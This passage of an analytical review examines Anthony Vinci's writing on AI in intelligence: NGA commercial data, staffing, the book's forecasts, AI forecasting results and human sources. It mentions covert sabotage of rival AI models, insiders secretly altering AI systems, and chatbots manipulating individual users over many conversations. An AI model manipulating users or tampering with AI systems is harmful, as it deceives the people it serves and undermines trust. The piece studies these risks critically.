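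Vinci also proposes covert action to slow rivals' AI. If the side with faster machines wins, slowing a rival's machines helps as much as speeding up one's own. Nobody outside government can say whether the United States has done this covertly, but it has openly tried to slow China through limits on advanced chip exports, introduced in October 2022.

The proposal is in tension with Vinci's own forecast. If machines help to judge whether war is coming, corrupting a rival's machine could make it miss a real threat or report a false one. An American operation to degrade a research model might also affect a warning system built from it. A country that discovered one act of sabotage would have reason to suspect sabotage in every later malfunction. Chip controls carry risks too, but they don't make a rival's warning systems less reliable in this way.

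### Commercial data and technical staff

The essay mentions commercial sensors only in passing and contains no recruitment plan. Vinci made a fuller case on both subjects through his work at NGA.

In 2017 Cardillo assigned Vinci to create a public-private partnership. NGA owned decades of images that analysts had already labeled, which companies need to train recognition algorithms. The agency would "invest" some of this material in a firm and receive improved data, new algorithms or trained models in return. Cardillo acknowledged unsolved problems with legal authority, declassification and licensing. He also put Vinci in charge of a new Office of Ventures and Innovation to promote new ideas inside the agency and with companies.

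NGA planned a contest to track illegal trafficking as a preview of the exchange. The winner would receive money and could also work with the agency on a joint project, with the release of NGA data to be negotiated. CSIS later looked at a similar idea, in which agencies give companies unclassified data to combine with public material, but was unsure that this would produce anything new.

Buying data is simpler, and NGA does a lot of it. In 2017 the agency had committed $40 million so far that fiscal year through a purchasing scheme called CIBORG. By May 2025 it had a $200 million contract, Luno B, with 13 companies supplying data and analysis. The two figures are not comparable, since the first covers part of a year and the second a whole contract. That month it also awarded the company Ursa $13.8 million to track oil production and storage around the world, the kind of economic intelligence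 Vinci wanted. Companies can also lend NGA a product for a free trial under an agreement that takes about two weeks to set up. The agency had made 53 such agreements since 2018, and more than a dozen had led to a contract or joint research.

The buying continued in 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Expands Access to Commercial Vendors for Satellite Data, AI Analytics* reported that Markham said the agency was increasingly buying data and analysis from private companies. Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026) gives an example from late 2025. After China said that debris had struck its space station, NGA used a commercial contract to confirm this within hours, and could share the result because it was unclassified.

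The money is less secure than this suggests. In 2025 the Trump administration considered cutting the National Reconnaissance Office's main program for commercial imagery from $300 million a year to $200 million, Defense One (2025) reported. Members of Congress resisted the cut, according to Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* (2025). It is also unclear how much imagery the government should buy. In September 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the agencies set goals and measures for their use of commercial imagery. More than two years later it had received no response from ODNI, according to Defense Daily's *No Comment from ODNI on Maximizing Commercial Imagery/Analytics, GAO Says*.

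Talent was the harder problem. Vinci told the 2025 panel that NGA had fewer than 10 data scientists when he proposed having 85 data and AI specialists, and that about 25 percent left each year. Colleagues thought the plan was insane. At that rate, keeping 85 people would mean replacing about 21 of them every year, and growing from 10 to 85 in three years would mean hiring about 105 people, or 35 a year.

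NGA could not match private salaries, so Vinci appealed to patriotism and to engineers' wish to build things nobody had built before. He said this persuaded the agency's first chief data scientist and many of those who later worked for him, but he did not say whether NGA reached 85. The pitch may work better for recruiting people than keeping them. The CIA's fellowships avoid part of this problem because outside experts are expected to leave after a year or two.

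### Battleships and carriers

Vinci cites the navy's refusal to replace battleships with aircraft carriers as an example of what happens to institutions that cling to old tools. The US Navy's history does not support this. It commissioned its first carrier, a converted coal ship, in 1922, and two large ones in 1927. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* broke away from the main fleet and launched a successful mock attack on the Panama Canal. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the navy had seven fleet carriers, and Congress had approved 18 more in 1940, along with seven battleships.

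The comparison is partly right. Many senior officers still expected battleships to decide a war with Japan, and it took the losses at Pearl Harbor to put carriers at the center of the fleet. But for most of the interwar period, carrier aircraft were too weak to be relied on to sink a battleship at sea, so a navy that scrapped its battleships in 1925 would have depended on planes that did not yet exist.

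The navy prepared by building the new force while keeping the old one. It set up a Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921 and tested carriers in exercises for almost two decades. A 1926 law reserved command of carriers for aviators, which gave ambitious officers a reason to learn to fly. This history supports Vinci's proposals for automation offices and a change of culture better than his own account of it does. It also suggests keeping human analysts until trials show that the machines work.

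### Law, oversight and error

Vinci's essay does not discuss privacy, law, oversight or what happens when the machines are wrong. There are reasonable grounds for leaving these out. The essay is a short piece meant to convince readers that a change was coming, and a forecast can be right whatever the law permits. Existing laws also apply to an agency whichever tools it uses, so it needs the same court order whether a person or a program listens to a call. Detailed rules for machines that nobody has built might regulate the wrong things.

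That defense works better for the forecast than for the recommendations, because several of them concern legal boundaries. A review of civilian and military intelligence would partly be about who may spy on whom. Commercial data raises legal questions too. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from a phone company, but an agency may be able to buy similar records from a data broker without one. Since the essay encourages agencies to collect and combine more data, it could have included a paragraph on these legal questions.

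The essay could also have discussed error. A CSIS brief does, though it too is an introduction to the subject, and it shares Treverton's view that analysts must be able to follow a machine's reasoning. The omission matters more here because the essay recommends sending intelligence straight to machines.

Public trust can decide whether an office survives. ODNI accused its own center on foreign influence of helping to justify censorship, then broke it up. Whether or not the charge was fair, the center's technical skill did not save it. Vinci showed he understood the problem in 2025, when he told the panel that Americans had no peacetime intelligence agency until 1947 because they did not trust intelligence officers, and that they probably still do not trust them completely. He added that Americans would not accept the CIA deciding what they see online.

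## What the 2025 book keeps, adds and revises

Henry Holt published Vinci's book *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution* on October 28, 2025, five years after the essay. In it, he keeps his forecast about machines but places it in a longer history, and he now asks ordinary citizens to take part in intelligence work. He has also changed his mind about how much of an analyst's job a machine can do.

### Four revolutions

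Vinci dates modern American intelligence to the Second World War, when President Franklin Roosevelt and William Donovan created the Office of Strategic Services (OSS). It was the first central agency to combine operations with research and to report to the president as well as to generals. The government closed it when the war ended, then founded the CIA in 1947 and later other permanent agencies to compete with the Soviet KGB. Vinci calls this professional era a golden age, but he said on From the Crows' Nest, a podcast about electronic warfare, that the agencies had become so good at keeping information in separate compartments that they missed the threat from al-Qaeda. After September 11 the government linked the agencies under a director of national intelligence. Vinci thinks China and AI are now forcing a fourth revolution.

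The essay described a single break, caused mainly by machines. Vinci now gives the enemy as much weight as the technology, and in a podcast interview, One Decision's *Why AI Is Making Espionage Much More Dangerous* (2026), he said all four revolutions involved both. That pattern fits al-Qaeda, which used the internet and cell phones, better than it fits the OSS, whose creation he explains mostly by the war. The history is also less encouraging than he suggests, because two of his three past revolutions followed a surprise attack. The OSS was created six months after Pearl Harbor, and the post of director of national intelligence three years after September 11. He wants the next revolution to come before a disaster, but Barger's count of failed reform commissions suggests that will be hard.

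In *From OSS to AI*, Glenn Gerstell, the National Security Agency's general counsel from 2015 to 2020, recommended the book for its depth and its clear account of the technology. But he found its basic thesis familiar, pointing to a 2022 book by Amy Zegart and his own 2019 article. The criticism is fair for the general claim that technology and new rivals will force the agencies to change, but less so for the idea of machines as customers for intelligence, which Vinci himself had put forward in 2020.

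### Machines and China

Much of the essay reappears in the book. In a passage that Gerstell quotes, Vinci writes that AI will automate intelligence "until we reach a point where machines spy on machines". He still compares spy agencies to trading firms and wants a National Economic Defense Center. He now illustrates the forecast with a drone that films a second drone, which is also filming, and sends the video to a third that can jam or strike. The third drone is an example of the essay's machine customers, though in interviews about the book Vinci spends much more time on citizens.

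He has also added a specific forecast. While writing the book, he expected AI to touch more than 90 percent of all intelligence within five years, and by late 2025 he thought it would take less than five. Later in the same From the Crows' Nest interview, he said that the United States should make it a goal for AI to do 90 percent of intelligence within a few years. That goal is much more demanding than the forecast, since AI has touched a report if it translated one sentence in it. The forecast may therefore come true soon without changing much. The goal is a long way off, at least at NGA, where automated tools did about 30 percent of basic analytic work in March 2026.

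Vinci's essay didn't discuss AI's errors. In the book, he accepts that AI makes mistakes and invents facts, but answers, "so do people". Agencies have moles and saboteurs, and their staff can't keep up with the data. He thinks the agencies will improve only by using AI, and cites Project Maven, whose executive team he joined at the start. Its leaders planned to have it working in the field within a year, when most military AI was still in the laboratory. His reply about human error is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine to be perfect. But analysts make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague often catches them. If every agency used the same model, they could all make the same mistake at once, and an adversary who discovered it could exploit it everywhere.

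Vinci likes to tell a story about how three countries would collect sand from a beach. The Americans would build a billion-dollar satellite to analyze it, and the Russians would land commandos from a submarine at night to fill a cup. The Chinese would send a thousand tourists to lie on the beach all day, then wring out their towels at home. He admits the story is loose, but it helps explain why he thinks AI suits China. Small Wars Journal's *The New Era of Global Espionage* (2026) summarizes his view that China gathers everything and sorts it later, while the United States collects to answer particular questions. Sorting used to be the hard part, but AI makes it much easier. If he is right, China could gain more from AI than the United States even with somewhat worse models.

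Gerstell complained that Vinci calls China an "existential threat" without examining how much the United States depends on trade with it. American companies in China give US agencies chances to collect intelligence, but the trade also makes operations there riskier. Vinci partly addressed this point in January 2026, though not in reply to Gerstell. He called himself a China hawk but told One Decision that when two economies are so connected, "all weapons are grenades and not bullets". Limits on chip exports, for example, might push China to make its own chips sooner and leave Washington without leverage. He thinks some trade lowers the risk of total war, and he worries about what will happen once neither country needs the other. The same caution should apply to his 2020 proposal for covert action against rival AI, which could also hurt the country that used it.

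### Everyone a target

The largest addition is the role of ordinary people. Authoritarian governments spy on their own populations to control them, and Vinci believes China is now extending this surveillance abroad. His main example is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, which he says gave China access to the telecommunications data of nearly every American. He also names TikTok, Huawei's network equipment and BGI Genomics, a Chinese company that collects DNA data. Some of his examples are predictions. He expects China to use video games for influence because Chinese investors own all of Riot Games and much of Epic Games, but he gives no case of this happening.

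Vinci argues that the public is a target because it holds the power in a democracy yet has less protection than the government. He thinks chatbots will make influence more effective, and calls the result "hacking minds". An advertisement shows many people the same picture, but a chatbot can find out what one person wants and influence that person over many conversations, as a case officer develops a source. Vinci sees the most danger when an authoritarian state owns the chatbot or has secretly taken it over. Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, supports part of Vinci's argument in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, writing that the best models already rival people at persuasion in limited settings.

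The technology also lets people outside government do intelligence work. Vinci's favorite example is Bellingcat, whose volunteers and journalists have used public material to investigate war crimes. At the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2025, Rebecca Weiner, the New York police department's deputy commissioner for intelligence and counterterrorism, described a similar change. Companies now have their own intelligence units, which send her department warnings every day, and some run human sources, which was once mostly the CIA's job. She said that anyone in intelligence who ignores open sources misses at least two-thirds of the picture. Cardillo put the figure for geospatial intelligence at 80 percent or more.

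Vinci wants everyone to learn some of these skills. Since foreign governments target individuals, he writes, "to counter it, we must all become spies". In a favorable review, *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution*, Gentile (2026) treats this call to citizens as the book's central purpose. Intelligence agencies would have to decide what to tell companies, charities and private citizens, some of whom might be under a foreign government's control. Vinci calls this probably the hardest problem to solve. Before September 11, the CIA would not share information with the FBI, although both belonged to the same government. He says the agencies will have to find a way, but doesn't describe one.

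### Training instead of censorship

Vinci wants intelligence agencies to go after the foreign spy services that spread disinformation, not police what citizens read. He told From the Crows' Nest that an American who knowingly spreads disinformation for such a service still has a right to speak, and that the FBI or CIA must not shut down that person's podcast. He therefore supports closing the federal office on foreign influence, whose work Gabbard's reorganization broke up. He would let private groups trace a campaign to its source and warn the public, but he doesn't want social media companies to control the warnings. A 1938 American law already takes a similar approach. It requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register and disclose it, but does not forbid them to speak.

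Vinci models the training on computer security. Hardly any Americans knew what that was in 1993, but companies and nonprofits then taught them to change passwords and distrust strange emails. Vinci wants schools to teach children to check a claim against several independent sources. He acknowledges a weakness in the comparison, since employers had a financial reason to protect their computers but have less reason to protect their employees' minds.

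The comparison is also weak because training individuals cannot stop some attacks. It may help someone recognize a forged video, but no telephone customer could have kept Salt Typhoon out of the phone company's network. Even in computer security, spam filters and automatic updates protect people who have had no training. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an audience member asked how to control the companies that sell personal data and how to educate the public, and Vinci answered only the second part. Weiner added that Americans willingly give private companies their most sensitive information, although the Constitution limits only what the government can do with it. A law on what those companies may sell would protect people with or without training.

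Gerstell thought nobody could object to more vigilance, but he doubted that putting more of the burden of national security on citizens was "desirable, realistic, or likely to be effective". Sir Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's MI6 and co-host of One Decision, thought mass education was feasible, but only if a government understood the problem and took the lead. He expected the public to resist until people saw how serious the threat was.

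Andrew Keen, who interviewed Vinci for Keen On America's *The Vinci Code*, rejected the whole idea as "paranoia layered upon paranoia". His written introduction offers no evidence against the threats Vinci describes, and the hacking of the telephone companies did happen. But people who learn to see foreign influence everywhere may dismiss true reports along with false ones, just as a warning system designed to allow for fake troop trains gives too little weight to real ones.

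### What machines can do of an analyst's work

In 2020 Vinci thought machines were unlikely to match human creativity and strategic thinking soon. He withdrew that view on November 7, 2025, on the same panel at the Council on Foreign Relations. Cardillo had just repeated the view that people, not machines, should handle the harder questions. Vinci said he used to think so too, but the technology had moved very fast. He now saw AI as creative, and expected it to have intuition "in the near term, at some level". The evidence he offered, that ChatGPT sometimes gives users an idea they had not thought of, was slight.

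Vinci expects the analyst's role to change radically, and compares this to the arrival of the calculator. Children still learn long division, although they will never need it, because it prepares them for harder mathematics. In the same way, agencies would teach people to analyze so that someone could explain the machine's conclusions to a president. By August 2026, according to Small Wars Journal, he wanted the agencies to go "all in", with AI doing the work and senior analysts checking it as they now check their juniors' drafts. But senior analysts developed their judgment as juniors, when others spent years correcting their work on real assignments. If AI takes those assignments, the agencies will need another way to train people to check its work.

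Cardillo preferred to pair people with machines. He recalled that after a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a master working with a computer could beat either one alone. That was true for some years, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little, and the example now supports Vinci.

Weiner doubted that AI would begin to displace analysts' judgment within a year or two, or perhaps five. She described hoax threats against polling places in New York and New Jersey that came with convincing Islamic State propaganda. Her staff knew the propaganda was fake because it included material from al-Qaeda, a rival group, but a language model could probably spot the same mistake. Her stronger point was that someone has to work out whether a particular person really intends violence, which often depends on human sources.

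Forecasting is one part of an analyst's work that outsiders can score. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 percent of the time. Vinci changed his mind before this evidence that the gap had narrowed, when the 20-point defeat was the latest result in Wilson's list. The best people still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

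De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people on political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he described changing his mind. In August 2026, with a bot leading a contest open to both people and models, he thought the two were close.

These contests suit machines in some ways. Metaculus said a typical question in the spring round was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Anyone can check the answer soon afterward, which is seldom true of a foreign leader's intentions. Some tests also give forecasters a market price to start from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. But *The copier line*, an analysis of the same benchmark,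 found that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse than the market price the test gave them and that none demonstrably beat it. A program could therefore do well by copying the price, but an intelligence agency usually has no market price for a question such as whether a general will join a coup.

AI has done less well on broader tests of office work. The research group Epoch AI gave models its own regular tasks, such as planning research projects, and graded their work by the standard it applies to staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models averaged 65 percent in October 2026. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard on any task, although the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing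 ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

That last weakness matters a great deal for intelligence. In a forecasting contest, somebody has already chosen the questions. Before September 11, the hard part was noticing that reports about flying lessons were important. The jump from 65 to 82 percent suggests models may soon overcome this weakness too, but on the evidence of late 2026, they are better at answering an analyst's questions than at working out which questions to ask.

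Vinci has a commercial interest in his argument, because an agency that took his advice on AI would be a natural customer for his company. He is a cofounder and the chief executive of Vico, which sells AI forecasting to governments, financial institutions and corporations, according to AZ TRT Podcast's *Predictive Forecasting*. He told Kalb that Vico was automating intelligence analysis, which he had tried to do at NGA before the technology was ready. He also said that Vico forecast "better than most people" without classified information, but he gave no scores, and most people are not professional forecasters. The tournament results are better evidence for his view than his account of Vico is.

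### More work for case officers

Vinci, who began his career as a case officer, thinks AI may increase the need for them. Dearlove asked him on One Decision whether technology would end face-to-face meetings with sources, and Vinci replied that "it may go the other way". If anyone can fake a voice or a message, people may trust only someone they have met, and agencies would need "many more case officers" who know the language and culture well enough to win that trust. Human sources could also help agencies get around a rival's automated defenses. For example, an engineer who helped build an AI system could explain how it works or secretly change it.

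These remarks partly fill a gap that Gerstell found in the book, which draws most of its examples from satellite imagery and covers human sources and intercepted communications in less detail. Mulligan discusses both at more length and also concludes that human sources will become more valuable. He imagines a government that uses AI to generate ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value. An eavesdropper might not be able to tell which calls were real, but a human source could know which call took place, even without knowing what was said.

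The same technology makes sources harder to meet. Cameras can record a case officer's movements, and software can search the recordings for a stranger who brushed past. Mulligan thinks such surveillance has limits, because a security service can investigate every paper cup that a known spy drops, in case it holds a message for a source, but not every cup that anyone drops in the street. He therefore expects a growing role for officers who do not pose as diplomats or other officials. He argues that each additional piece of human intelligence is becoming more valuable, and notes that this would hold even if the total amount fell. Human sources could thus become more valuable, as Vinci expects, without the agencies needing many more people to run them.
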